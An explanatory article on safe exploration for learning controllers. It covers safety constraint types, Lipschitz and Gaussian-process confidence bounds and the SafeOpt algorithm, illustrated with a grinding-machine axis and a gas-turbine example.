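# Safe exploration: how a learner can choose experiments that are provably safe to run on a real system

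## Why a learner needs proof of safety before each trial

Safe exploration is the study of how a learner can gather data by acting on a system while keeping to the system's safety constraints throughout learning, not only at the end. The learner may be a program that controls a robot, an industrial plant or a medical device. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold, such as a temperature limit, a minimum distance from an obstacle or a maximum dose. The subject lies between control engineering and reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. Safe exploration is difficult because the learner has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and some of them could break something or hurt someone.

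### A gain that engineers must tune on the machine

In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Khosravi, König and colleagues tuned the controller for one axis of a computer-controlled grinding machine, a motor-driven slide with a mass of about 389 kg. The controller compares the slide's position with its target and pushes in proportion to the error. The gain sets how hard it pushes for a given error, and this controller has one gain for position errors and another for velocity errors. Low gains leave the slide sluggish. Higher gains correct errors faster, but at a critical value the slide starts to vibrate. Well beyond that value, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and a heavy slide doing this can wreck the machine.

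In the field's terms, the state is the slide's position and velocity at a given moment, and the action is the force the controller commands from the motor. The dynamics determine how a state and an action produce the next state, and here they include inertia, friction and the uneven pull of the motor's magnets. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state, so each pair of gains defines a policy. The reward is a number that scores the result, and here it is higher when there is less overshoot and vibration. Exploration means trying an action or policy that does not look best given current knowledge, in order to learn something.

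Ordinary reinforcement learning would discover the dangerous gains by trying them, even with a heavy penalty for damage. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that the learner has to violate a constraint often enough for the penalty to spread through its estimates before it starts to avoid the violation. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that two common exploration rules do nothing to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks a random action in a small share of steps, and R-max treats every unexplored action as if it were a good one. According to the same paper, a more sophisticated explorer, which pursues one plan over many steps, may do more harm than random actions would.

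Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to pick the next one. It needs far fewer trials but has a similar defect. The most informative settings tend to lie far from the ones already tried, so it often runs unstable controllers early on. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports this problem in earlier work on robots.

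Simulation can replace only some of these experiments, because the best settings on a model can differ widely from the best safe settings on the real machine. The grinding-machine team built a model of their axis, on which the best position and velocity gains were 45.5 and 5.9. On the machine itself, the best gains inside the safe range were 27.75 and 1.43, right at the edge of that range. Copying the simulated optimum to the real slide would have set the velocity gain about four times too high.

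### What "safe" can mean

Researchers use "safe" for several different properties, and a guarantee of one does not guarantee another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common formulations of safety constraints in reinforcement learning alone, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The simplest safety constraint requires some cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ of the current state and action to stay at or below a threshold $d$ at every time step $t$. Dalal and colleagues give the example of data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below their thresholds, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a maximum dose each time a drug is administered.

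A looser constraint limits the expected accumulated cost, which is the average, over many runs, of the total cost of a run: $E[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)] \le d$. This is the standard constraint in a constrained Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep within a limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates accumulated cost with an electric car, whose total energy use before the next charging station must not exceed the charge in its battery. If average use equals the charge, the car meets the constraint on expected cost but may still run out of charge on a fair share of trips.

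When the cost counts unsafe steps, a budget on the expected cost also limits the probability that a run is ever unsafe, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A policy with an expected count of 0.01 therefore fails in at most one run in a hundred. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, uses this fact to define its cost. Over a run of $T+1$ states, each unsafe state has cost $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe state has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$. If the expected total is zero or less, the probability of ever being unsafe is at most $\delta$. This holds exactly if later costs count in full, and approximately if the learner discounts them. However, a budget on the expected count can also rule out a policy that rarely fails. If a policy goes wrong in one run out of a hundred but then stays unsafe for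 fifty steps, its expected count is 0.5, so a budget of 0.01 excludes it even though its failure rate is 1%.

The two surveys disagree about which kind of limit is harder to work with. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* calls every-step limits significantly harder because they must hold regardless of noise, while Wachi and colleagues call them easier to handle in both theory and practice. Both are probably right about different things. An every-step limit is harder to satisfy, but a supervisor can check it against the proposed action without forecasting the rest of the run.

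Stability is another separate property, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes as the robot's motion converging to a desired path. A stable slide can still overshoot and hit something before it settles. Engineers often use one property as a proxy for another. Khosravi and colleagues capped overshoot because it is sensitive to approaching instability, and Berkenkamp and colleagues set a minimum performance score because unstable controllers typically score badly. These proxies are sensible, but proving that a controller satisfies one proves stability only as far as the proxy reliably indicates it.

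A learner must also check that it can return to safety, because a state can satisfy every limit now and still leave no sure way to avoid damage later. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a simplified gas turbine in which high output causes humming that can damage the combustion chamber. The fuel setting runs from 0 to 1 and can change by only 0.05 per step, and each step multiplies strong humming by twice the new fuel setting. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 2, the paper's equations give a reward of about 3.5, roughly three times the optimal policy's average, and no limit is broken. But the fuel cannot come down fast enough. Even if the controller cuts it by the full 0.05 at every step, the humming climbs to 3.6, 6.1 and 9.8, crossing the damage threshold at the third step. Hans and colleagues call such a state supercritical,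 meaning that no policy starting from it can guarantee that damage will be avoided.

### How sure, and from when

*Safe Learning in Robotics* ranks safety claims in three levels: the system is certain to satisfy its constraints, it satisfies them with a stated probability, or its design only encourages it to satisfy them. Certainty requires hard bounds on noise and model error. A learner that relies on a statistical model can usually guarantee safety only with high probability, and that probability may apply to each trial or to the whole learning process. If each trial is safe with probability 99.9% and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand trials is 63%. A useful guarantee therefore covers the whole learning process.

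Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee of this sort in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With high probability, every policy their learner runs, from the first episode to the last, keeps its expected cost within budget. The guarantee has a small chance of failing, and even when it holds, a single episode may go over budget because the budget limits only the average cost.

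Many algorithms described as safe reinforcement learning do not guarantee safety during training. They are designed to produce a final policy that respects the constraint, and they allow violations before then. Wachi and colleagues' table of methods lists safety guarantees during training and after convergence separately, and several of the best-known algorithms, including constrained policy optimization, have neither. Violations during training do no damage if the policy is trained in simulation and then frozen, but on the grinding machine, a training run could break the machine.

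### Why no guarantee is possible without prior knowledge

A learner that knows only that the settings it has tried on a machine were safe cannot be sure that any other setting is safe. The same data could come from a machine that handles the new setting well or from one that breaks at that setting. A learner that works from the data alone can't tell these machines apart, so if it would try the setting on the first, it would also try it on the second. Without other knowledge, it can be sure of safety only by never trying anything new, which rules out even the first trial.

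The argument holds however much data the learner has, because a continuous range of gains always contains untried values, including values between two safe ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge generally ill-posed.

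Most of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. It usually measures a learner by its regret, the gap between the reward the learner collected and the reward the best policy would have collected, and counts the learner as successful if its average regret per step shrinks to zero. A learner whose total regret equals the square root of the number of steps meets this standard. After a million steps, its average regret is one thousandth, but its total regret is a thousand. That total is acceptable if a unit of regret is a lost point in a game.

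A learner can get some of the knowledge it needs by asking a mentor, but it still needs an assumption that carries the advice from one situation to the next. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that may consult a mentor and assume that advice for one situation stays nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss of at most a constant times the distance between the two. They prove that in the worst case such a learner either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. If the learner also knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting, both the overall added risk and the rate of questions go to zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to a learner that must earn high reward as well as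 avoid disaster. Amodei and colleagues raise the more practical worry that exploratory actions may come too often or too fast for a person to judge.

### The three ingredients of every method

The argument also shows that a method needs three parts. The first trial has to be justified by something other than the data, so the method needs an initial safe set of actions, settings or policies known to be safe before learning starts. Safe trials alone prove nothing about untried ones, so the method also needs an assumption that limits how the system can vary. The safe set and the assumption only determine which trials are permitted, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Without that rule, the learner could stay at its starting point forever.

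The initial safe set is usually the easiest to check, because somebody has already run the system there. In the data-centre cooling example from *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017), operators can set the fans and the water flow very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cold enough. Other methods rely on assumptions that are harder to check. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy stays within budget, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that their prior knowledge allows.

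Most of the difficulty comes from the limiting assumption. Its simplest form is a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes. If $g(x)$ is the overshoot at gain $x$, then $g(x') \le g(x) + L\,|x' - x|$ for any other gain $x'$. Suppose the overshoot at gain 20 is 1 unit, the limit is 3 units, and overshoot changes by at most 0.5 units per unit of gain. Then every gain from 20 to 24 is certified without a trial. If a trial at 24 shows an overshoot of only 1.5, the certificate extends to 27. But if the true slope somewhere is 2 instead of 0.5, the certificate doesn't guarantee safety, and the measurement at gain 20 can't reveal the error. An engineer who knows the physics may be able to justify a value of $L$. Measurements alone can neither establish $L$ nor certify an untried setting, because they don't rule out a steeper change where no one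 has measured.

The rule for choosing trials has to weigh what the learner would find out from a trial against how well the system would perform during it. A learner that always picks the best-looking safe setting may never gather the evidence needed to certify a better one that has not yet been proven safe.

The grinding-machine team had informal versions of all three. They started from the machine's nominal gains, raised one gain at a time, and stopped when a vibration component of the position error passed 0.4 mm. This procedure makes sense only if vibration builds up gradually enough to pass the threshold before anything breaks. It also treats each gain's limit separately, although the two gains interact. The scan took 26 experiments. The team then used 15 more to train the statistical model and another five to find the optimum with gains capped at 75% of their critical values. Performance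 there was more than 20% better than at the nominal setting. Within the capped range, the rule for choosing trials weighted each candidate's expected improvement by its probability of meeting the overshoot limit. Such a rule makes unsafe trials less likely to be chosen but does not exclude them. In simulated runs of 50 trials, the median number of violations was one.

### Early history

The tension between learning about a system and controlling it predates reinforcement learning. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described a controller with two jobs on an uncertain process. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarises these as directing the state towards the objective and probing the process to improve later control. Feldbaum named this dual control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control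 and Learning* (2021) adds that he wanted the controller to probe cautiously, to keep the control action stable.

*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates Feldbaum's idea with what machine-learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which the controller takes into account observations it has yet to make. The optimal dual controller is intractable in general, as *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes, so engineers have worked with approximations ever since. Feldbaum's caution resulted from minimising an expected cost, with no separate limit on how the controller could probe the plant.

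In 2008, Hans and colleagues, a group around Siemens, limited which actions a learner could try. They paired a backup policy, which can lead the system from a critical state back to a safe one, with a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took a given action and then handed control to the backup policy. The learner takes an action only if that estimate stays above the damage threshold, and it explores outwards level by level from a safe starting state. For an existing plant, the backup policy can be the old controller, if that controller acts safely. In the turbine simulation, the backup policy was a single rule that raised the fuel if it was at or below 0.4 and lowered it otherwise. Exploration stayed safe, and the data were good enough to recover the optimal policy. With a backup policy learned from a short demonstration of 324 transitions,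 the learner rejected actions unnecessarily early and explored less. But the safety function was a fitted curve, extrapolated to untried actions, and Hans and colleagues left open how to estimate its error.

Amodei and colleagues brought the topic to a wider audience in 2016, when they listed safe exploration among five practical problems of accident risk in AI. Their running example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They grant that a hard-coded rule is often enough. For example, a robot helicopter can have an override that makes it climb when it gets too close to the ground. But a system that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for its designers to write a rule against each. They also point to more principled approaches, including one that models safety separately from performance and keeps to the safety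 limit with high probability. This requires an estimate of how wrong the model might be at a setting nobody has tried.

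## Predicting untried actions from tried ones, with error bounds

The simplest such estimate uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, with an extra allowance for noisy measurements. Let $f(x)$ be the safety margin at setting $x$, for example how far the slide's vibration stays below its limit, so that a setting is safe when $f(x) \ge 0$. The learner tries a setting and reads $y$, the true margin plus noise. If the noise never exceeds $E$, the true margin there is at least $y - E$, and at a distance $d$ it is at least

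$$y - E - L\,d.$$

Suppose the reading at gain 24 is 1.2, the noise is at most 0.2, and $L$ is 0.2 per unit of gain. The learner can then certify every gain from 24 to 29 as safe. Without noise, it could certify gains up to 30. With several readings, the learner computes this lower bound from each and keeps the highest.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner that starts from safe settings and adds only settings that pass this test never makes an unsafe trial. This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, as long as $L$ and the noise limit $E$ are correct. The proof also works if the noise limit differs between settings, or if a known curve replaces the straight line $L\,d$. An engineer may be able to justify $E$, like $L$, on physical grounds, because $E$ is the sensor's largest possible error.

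One drawback is that the bound assumes the steepest possible fall in every direction, even where the measured margin is flat. It also can't average out noise, so repeating a reading helps only if the new value happens to be higher than the earlier ones. And the readings must be close together, so the number needed grows quickly with the number of settings. A grid with ten values per gain has a hundred points for two gains and ten thousand for four.

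### Gaussian process regression

Most work on Bayesian optimisation for controller tuning uses a richer model, Gaussian process regression, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers 110 hardware studies. The model starts from a kernel $k(x, x')$, a function that sets how strongly the values at settings $x$ and $x'$ are assumed to vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, which equals 1 when the settings are the same, 0.61 when they are one length-scale $\ell$ apart and 0.14 when they are two apart. The Matérn kernel, also common, allows rougher functions, and its parameter $\nu$ sets how rough.

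After $t$ readings, the model gives each untried setting a prediction, the posterior mean $\mu_t(x)$, and a measure of uncertainty, the posterior standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$:

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $y_t$ is the vector of readings, $k_t(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each tried setting, $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of tried settings, and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights that depend on where the readings were taken.

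This example uses a length-scale of 10, $\lambda = 0.01$, and readings of 1.5 at gain 20 and 1.2 at gain 24. The kernel value between the two gains is 0.923. Gain 22 is midway between them and has a kernel value of 0.9802 with each, so both readings get the same weight, 0.9802 / (1.01 + 0.923) = 0.5071. The prediction is 0.5071 × (1.5 + 1.2) = 1.37. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.9802 × 0.5071, or about 0.006, so the standard deviation is 0.077. At gain 26, beyond both readings, the weights are −0.364 and 1.304. The first weight is negative because the model extends the downward trend from 20 to 24. The prediction is 1.02, and the standard deviation is 0.163, about twice that at gain 22. Far from both readings, the prediction returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, their values before any data.

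The formula for $\sigma_t$ contains the tried settings but not the readings, so a learner can work out before running a trial how much it would reduce uncertainty. The drawback is that a reading far from the prediction does not widen the error bar.

### Why an ordinary error bar is not enough

The usual error bar, two standard deviations either side of the mean, has about a 95% chance of containing the true value at one setting, chosen in advance and examined once. A learner searching for safe settings compares many of them after every trial, and a single wrong error bar can mislead it. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) account for this by dividing the permitted failure probability among all settings and all trials. Under their formula, with a thousand settings and a total failure probability of 1%, the error bar at the hundredth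 trial must extend 6.5 standard deviations either side of the mean.

Even that wider bar depends on the Bayesian assumption that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. A particular grinding machine has one fixed response to its gains, and only the measurement noise is random. An engineer wants a guarantee for that machine, not for an average over hypothetical machines. Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that random draws from a Gaussian process are, with probability one, rougher than any function their fixed-function theorem covers. When Fiedler and colleagues tested the two-standard-deviation bar on fixed functions in 2024, it failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average.

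The learner also chooses each setting based on past readings, so its choices depend on the noise in those readings. For example, it may try a region because noise made that region look safe. The usual error bounds for settings fixed in advance don't cover this case.

*On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) gives a short proof that handles both the repeated looks and the self-chosen settings. It constructs a quantity from the accumulated noise that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, whatever the learner does next. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this quantity ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100, no matter how long they play or how they use earlier results to choose their bets.

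### The confidence factor

The resulting guarantee has a simple form. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every setting $x$ and after every trial $t$,

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x).$$

The multiplier $\beta_t$ is the confidence factor. A learner can compute it from its data with

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + K_t/\lambda\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

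The two terms bound two sources of error. Each reading is the true value plus noise, and the prediction is a weighted sum of readings, so its error is the error the regression would make with noiseless readings plus the error the noise adds. The first is at most $B\,\sigma_t(x)$, and the second is at most the remaining term times $\sigma_t(x)$.

$B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different settings, together with the limits of such sums. For a sum with weights $\alpha_i$ at centres $x_i$, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)$. With the kernel from the example, the smallest norm of any function that equals 1 at both gain 20 and gain 24 is 1.02. A function that goes from 1 at gain 20 to −1 at gain 24 has a norm of at least 5.1. If the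 length-scale were 2 instead of 10, that minimum would be only 1.5, because rapid changes add less to the norm when the length-scale is shorter. A value of $B$ can therefore be interpreted only for a specified kernel.

A bound on a function's norm also limits its slope. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, note that the function's values at two settings differ by at most its norm times a distance defined by the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel with length-scale $\ell$, a norm bound of $B$ therefore limits the slope to $B/\ell$. With $B = 2$ and $\ell = 10$, the limit is 0.2, the same as in the Lipschitz example. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use the kernel distance this way, so they don't have to assume a separate Lipschitz constant.

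Given everything that has happened so far, the noise must average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Noise that always stays between $-R$ and $R$ satisfies the tail condition. The guarantee also holds for positive values of the assumed variance $\lambda$ other than $R^2$, though the width of the bound changes. The permitted failure probability $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm, so reducing it widens the bound slowly. The determinant measures how informative the readings have been.

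In the two-reading example, let $B = 2$, $R = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The logarithm of the determinant is 7.43, and $2\ln 100$ is 9.21. The square root of their sum is 4.08, so $\beta$ is 6.08. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.0001 would raise $\beta$ only to 7.08. The table compares the resulting lower bounds with the two-standard-deviation bar and with the Lipschitz bound for noise of at most 0.2.

| Gain | Prediction | Standard deviation | Prediction minus 2 standard deviations | Lower bound with β = 6.08 | Lipschitz lower bound |
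|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.37 | 0.077 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 26 | 1.02 | 0.163 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 0.81 | 0.271 | 0.27 | −0.83 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.402 | −0.19 | −1.83 | −0.20 |

The ordinary error bar would allow a gain of 28, but the rigorous Gaussian process bound allows gains only up to just over 26. The Lipschitz bound also allows 28, but it requires a stronger assumption about the sensor, that its error never exceeds 0.2. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 exceeds that limit in about one reading in twenty, and a single such reading can invalidate the Lipschitz certificate.

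If the noise has a hard limit, it is worth using. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses convex optimisation to find the tightest bounds possible given a noise limit and a norm bound. In one test with readings on a grid, the average gap between upper and lower bounds was 20 with this method and 1,090 with a Gaussian process bound.

An engineer can partly check the noise assumption by repeating a trial at a known safe setting, which shows how large the noise is there but not whether it grows elsewhere. No comparable check exists for $B$. In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that an engineer could use to derive a numerical bound from realistic knowledge of the system. Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data, which requires a further assumption.

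### How the factor became small enough to use

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bound of this form for a fixed function. In the notation used here, their confidence factor is $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$, where $\gamma_t$, the maximum information gain, is the most information that any $t$ readings could provide about the function. With a noise level of 1, a norm bound of 2, a failure probability of 1%, an information gain of 10 and 50 trials, the factor is about 1,360, which makes the error bars too wide for any practical learner to certify anything new.

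Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it with $B + R\sqrt{2(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$, which is about 7.6 for the same numbers. Their proof also allows unbounded noise, such as normally distributed noise. But a learner still needs a value for $\gamma$, and the published growth rates leave out the constants needed to calculate one.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, observed that a controller designer needs the error bound only after collecting the data. They therefore computed the determinant in the bound from the actual readings instead of using the worst case over all possible readings. In their main experiment, they drew 50 functions with a known norm and generated 10,000 data sets for each. The whole function stayed within the bound every time. Their stated formula omits a factor of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$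 that appears in the proof, so the confidence factors they report, between 4.2 and 5.0, are too low for their noise setting. Even these values never failed, which suggests that the correct bound is wider than necessary for functions like theirs. This doesn't show that a smaller factor would be safe in general, because, as they warn, a random generator may rarely produce the functions that come closest to breaking the bound.

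Abbasi-Yadkori had already proved a better result in a 2012 doctoral thesis, *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*. It is an inequality from which the formula for $\beta_t$ given above follows. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the result as largely overlooked and note that others had since rediscovered weaker versions. Fiedler and colleagues wrote out the confidence factor explicitly in 2024, but their displayed formula omits a square root on the determinant, which makes the factor larger than necessary and therefore conservative.

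In the meantime, many experimenters had set the factor to 2, 3 or 4. This often worked, but the proof no longer applied to their experiments. The computable formula removes the main excuse for doing this, although it still requires a trustworthy $B$.

These bounds can be tightened further only in some cases. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Tor Lattimore that no general bound of this type can depend more weakly on the information gain. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) uses the variance of the noise to get a tighter bound when typical noise is much smaller than its worst case. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, bound the expected highest and lowest values over unseen data. Because this bounds only an average, it can't replace a bound that must hold at every setting the learner might try.

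### Information gain and the number of trials

The information gain of a set of readings is half the logarithm of the determinant in the formula for $\beta_t$. In the running example, the first reading contributes 2.31. A second reading at the same gain would add only 0.34, because it mostly repeats the first. One at gain 24, four units away, adds 1.41, and one very far away would add another 2.31. The maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ is the largest total that any $T$ readings could reach:

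$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\det(I + K_T/\lambda).$$

The bound $\gamma_T$ on information gain limits how many trials a learner can make at settings where it is still uncertain. Srinivas and colleagues show that the information gain equals the sum of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\lambda)$ over the trials, where $\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ is the standard deviation of the prediction at setting $x_t$ just before the learner tries it. Each trial at a setting with standard deviation $s$ or more therefore adds at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + s^2/\lambda)$. The total cannot exceed $\gamma_T$, so there can be at most $2\gamma_T / \ln(1 + s^2/\lambda)$ such trials.

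With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ of 10, a learner can make at most 28 trials at settings whose standard deviation is 0.1 or more. If it always picks the most uncertain setting available, the standard deviation must be below 0.1 at every available setting by the 29th trial. For a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is 89 trials. But to certify a setting, the learner needs a small $\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$, and the confidence factor $\beta_t$ grows roughly with the square root of the information gain. The number of trials required for a fixed target accuracy therefore grows roughly with the square of $\gamma_T$. If $\gamma_T$ grew at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, this argument would not guarantee that the learner reaches its target.

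The growth rate of $\gamma_T$ depends on the kernel and the number of adjustable settings, $d$. For the squared exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues prove that $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$, which is eventually slower than any positive power of $T$. For the rougher Matérn kernel, their bound is $T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu + d(d+1))}$, up to a logarithmic factor. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) lowers the exponent to $d/(2\nu + d)$, and Whitehouse and colleagues use this newer rate. With $\nu = 2.5$, the newer exponent is below one half for up to four settings, compared with only one setting for the older exponent.

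These rates describe long-run growth and are of little use for an experiment of a thousand trials. At $T = 1{,}000$, $(\log T)^{d+1}$ is about 48 for one setting and about 15,700 for four, far more than the number of trials. A designer can instead simulate a learner that always picks the most uncertain action, which requires no readings from the system. The learner collects at least 63% of the maximum information, so dividing the amount it collects by 0.63 gives an upper bound on $\gamma_T$.

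The same method applies when the unknown function is a robot's dynamics rather than a score. Vignola and colleagues fit one Gaussian process to each coordinate of the next state and divide the failure probability among the coordinates. To prove that learning ends after finitely many episodes, they assume that the cube of the maximum information gain grows more slowly than the number of observations. This is a stricter condition than the one in the argument above, which uses the square.

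### Neural network ensembles

Exact Gaussian process regression solves a system with one equation per reading, so computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. This is manageable for fifty readings that each come from a separate experiment on a machine. But a robot that records its state many times a second soon produces too many readings, and a simple kernel over dozens of state variables needs a lot of data to make useful predictions.

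Many researchers use an ensemble of neural networks. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and average the outputs to get a prediction. They use the spread of the outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data could reduce. Ensembles can handle large data sets and many variables, and the spread usually grows as inputs get farther from the training data.

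But no theorem comparable to the Gaussian process bound connects the networks' disagreement to the true error. The Gaussian process proof works because $\sigma_t(x)$ limits the error for every function of a given norm. Networks with the same architecture and training data may all extrapolate in the same wrong way, so their disagreement can be small where the prediction is bad. Multiplying the disagreement by a larger factor doesn't help if it is close to zero.

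Vignola and colleagues use both kinds of model. They prove safety for a version that draws random functions from a Gaussian process and requires a policy to be safe under all of them. The proof needs enough draws that at least one is probably close to the true dynamics everywhere. With a norm bound of 2, four state coordinates and a 1% failure probability, this takes at least 13,700 draws by their formula, and more if the match must be closer. They report that far fewer are enough in practice. For high-dimensional tasks they replace the draws with a neural ensemble. Nobody can calculate how likely a training run is to end up near the true dynamics, so the evidence that this version is safe comes from their tests rather than the proof.

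## Expanding the set of safe settings one trial at a time

Error bounds determine which settings a learner may try, but not which one it should try next. The choice is simplest when every trial is a separate run. The learner fixes the settings, such as the gains of a controller, runs the machine for a set time, records how well it performed, and starts again from the same conditions. Stenger and colleagues describe a cart that balances a pole. The gains stay fixed for a 30-second run in which the cart's target position jumps three times, and a single number sums up the errors and control effort. The learner doesn't need to know the control law, so it can even tune a manufacturer's proprietary controller.

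In this case, one run has no effect on the next. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied only this case in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* because it allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than problems in which each action changes the system's state. Most later work on safe tuning builds on their algorithm, SafeOpt.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt needs a finite list of candidate settings, at least one setting known to be safe, a Gaussian process model with a valid confidence factor $\beta_t$, and a Lipschitz constant $L$. In the original version, one score measures both performance and safety, and a setting is safe if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers often need two measures, because a controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot. The steps below therefore use a safety margin $f(x)$, which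 must be at least 0, and a separate performance score. The original version is the special case where the margin is the score minus the threshold.

1. **Compute bounds.** For each candidate, the model gives an interval for the margin, $\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. The learner keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals, so the lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ never falls and the upper bound $u_t(x)$ never rises. It does the same for performance.
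2. **Compute the safe set.** A candidate $x'$ belongs to the safe set $S_t$ if some setting $x$ in the previous safe set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$.
3. **Find the expanders.** These are the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set if their margins turned out to be as high as the upper bound allows. Formally, $x$ is an expander if $u_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$ for some $x'$ outside $S_t$.
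4. **Find the maximisers.** These are the safe settings that could still be the best. The upper bound on their performance is at least as high as the best lower bound on performance anywhere in the safe set.
5. **Run a trial and update.** The learner runs the expander or maximiser with the widest interval, adds the readings to the model, and returns to step 1.

The learner uses lower bounds on the margin to determine which settings it may run, and upper bounds only to judge which of those are worth running. If an upper bound is too high, the learner may waste a trial, but the trial is still safe.

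To see whether the expanders are necessary, Sui and colleagues tested a learner that runs the certified setting with the highest upper bound. They used 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each and 100 trials per run. On average, SafeOpt found better settings. Reaching a better region sometimes requires testing poor settings just above the threshold, which the simpler learner's rule doesn't favor. Another option is to run whichever certified setting is most uncertain. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, argue against this because it uses trials to learn the whole function, including parts that can neither contain the optimum nor help expand the certified set.

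The candidates can be any items whose similarity a kernel can describe, not just points on a line or a grid. In one test, Sui and colleagues used SafeOpt to recommend films from a database of real ratings, and counted a recommendation as safe if the user's rating was at least the average of all ratings. For one user, the only film known to be safe at the start was *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four picks were all safe, while an ordinary Bayesian optimiser's fourth pick, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. Across all users, SafeOpt still made unsafe recommendations, though rarely.

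### A worked example

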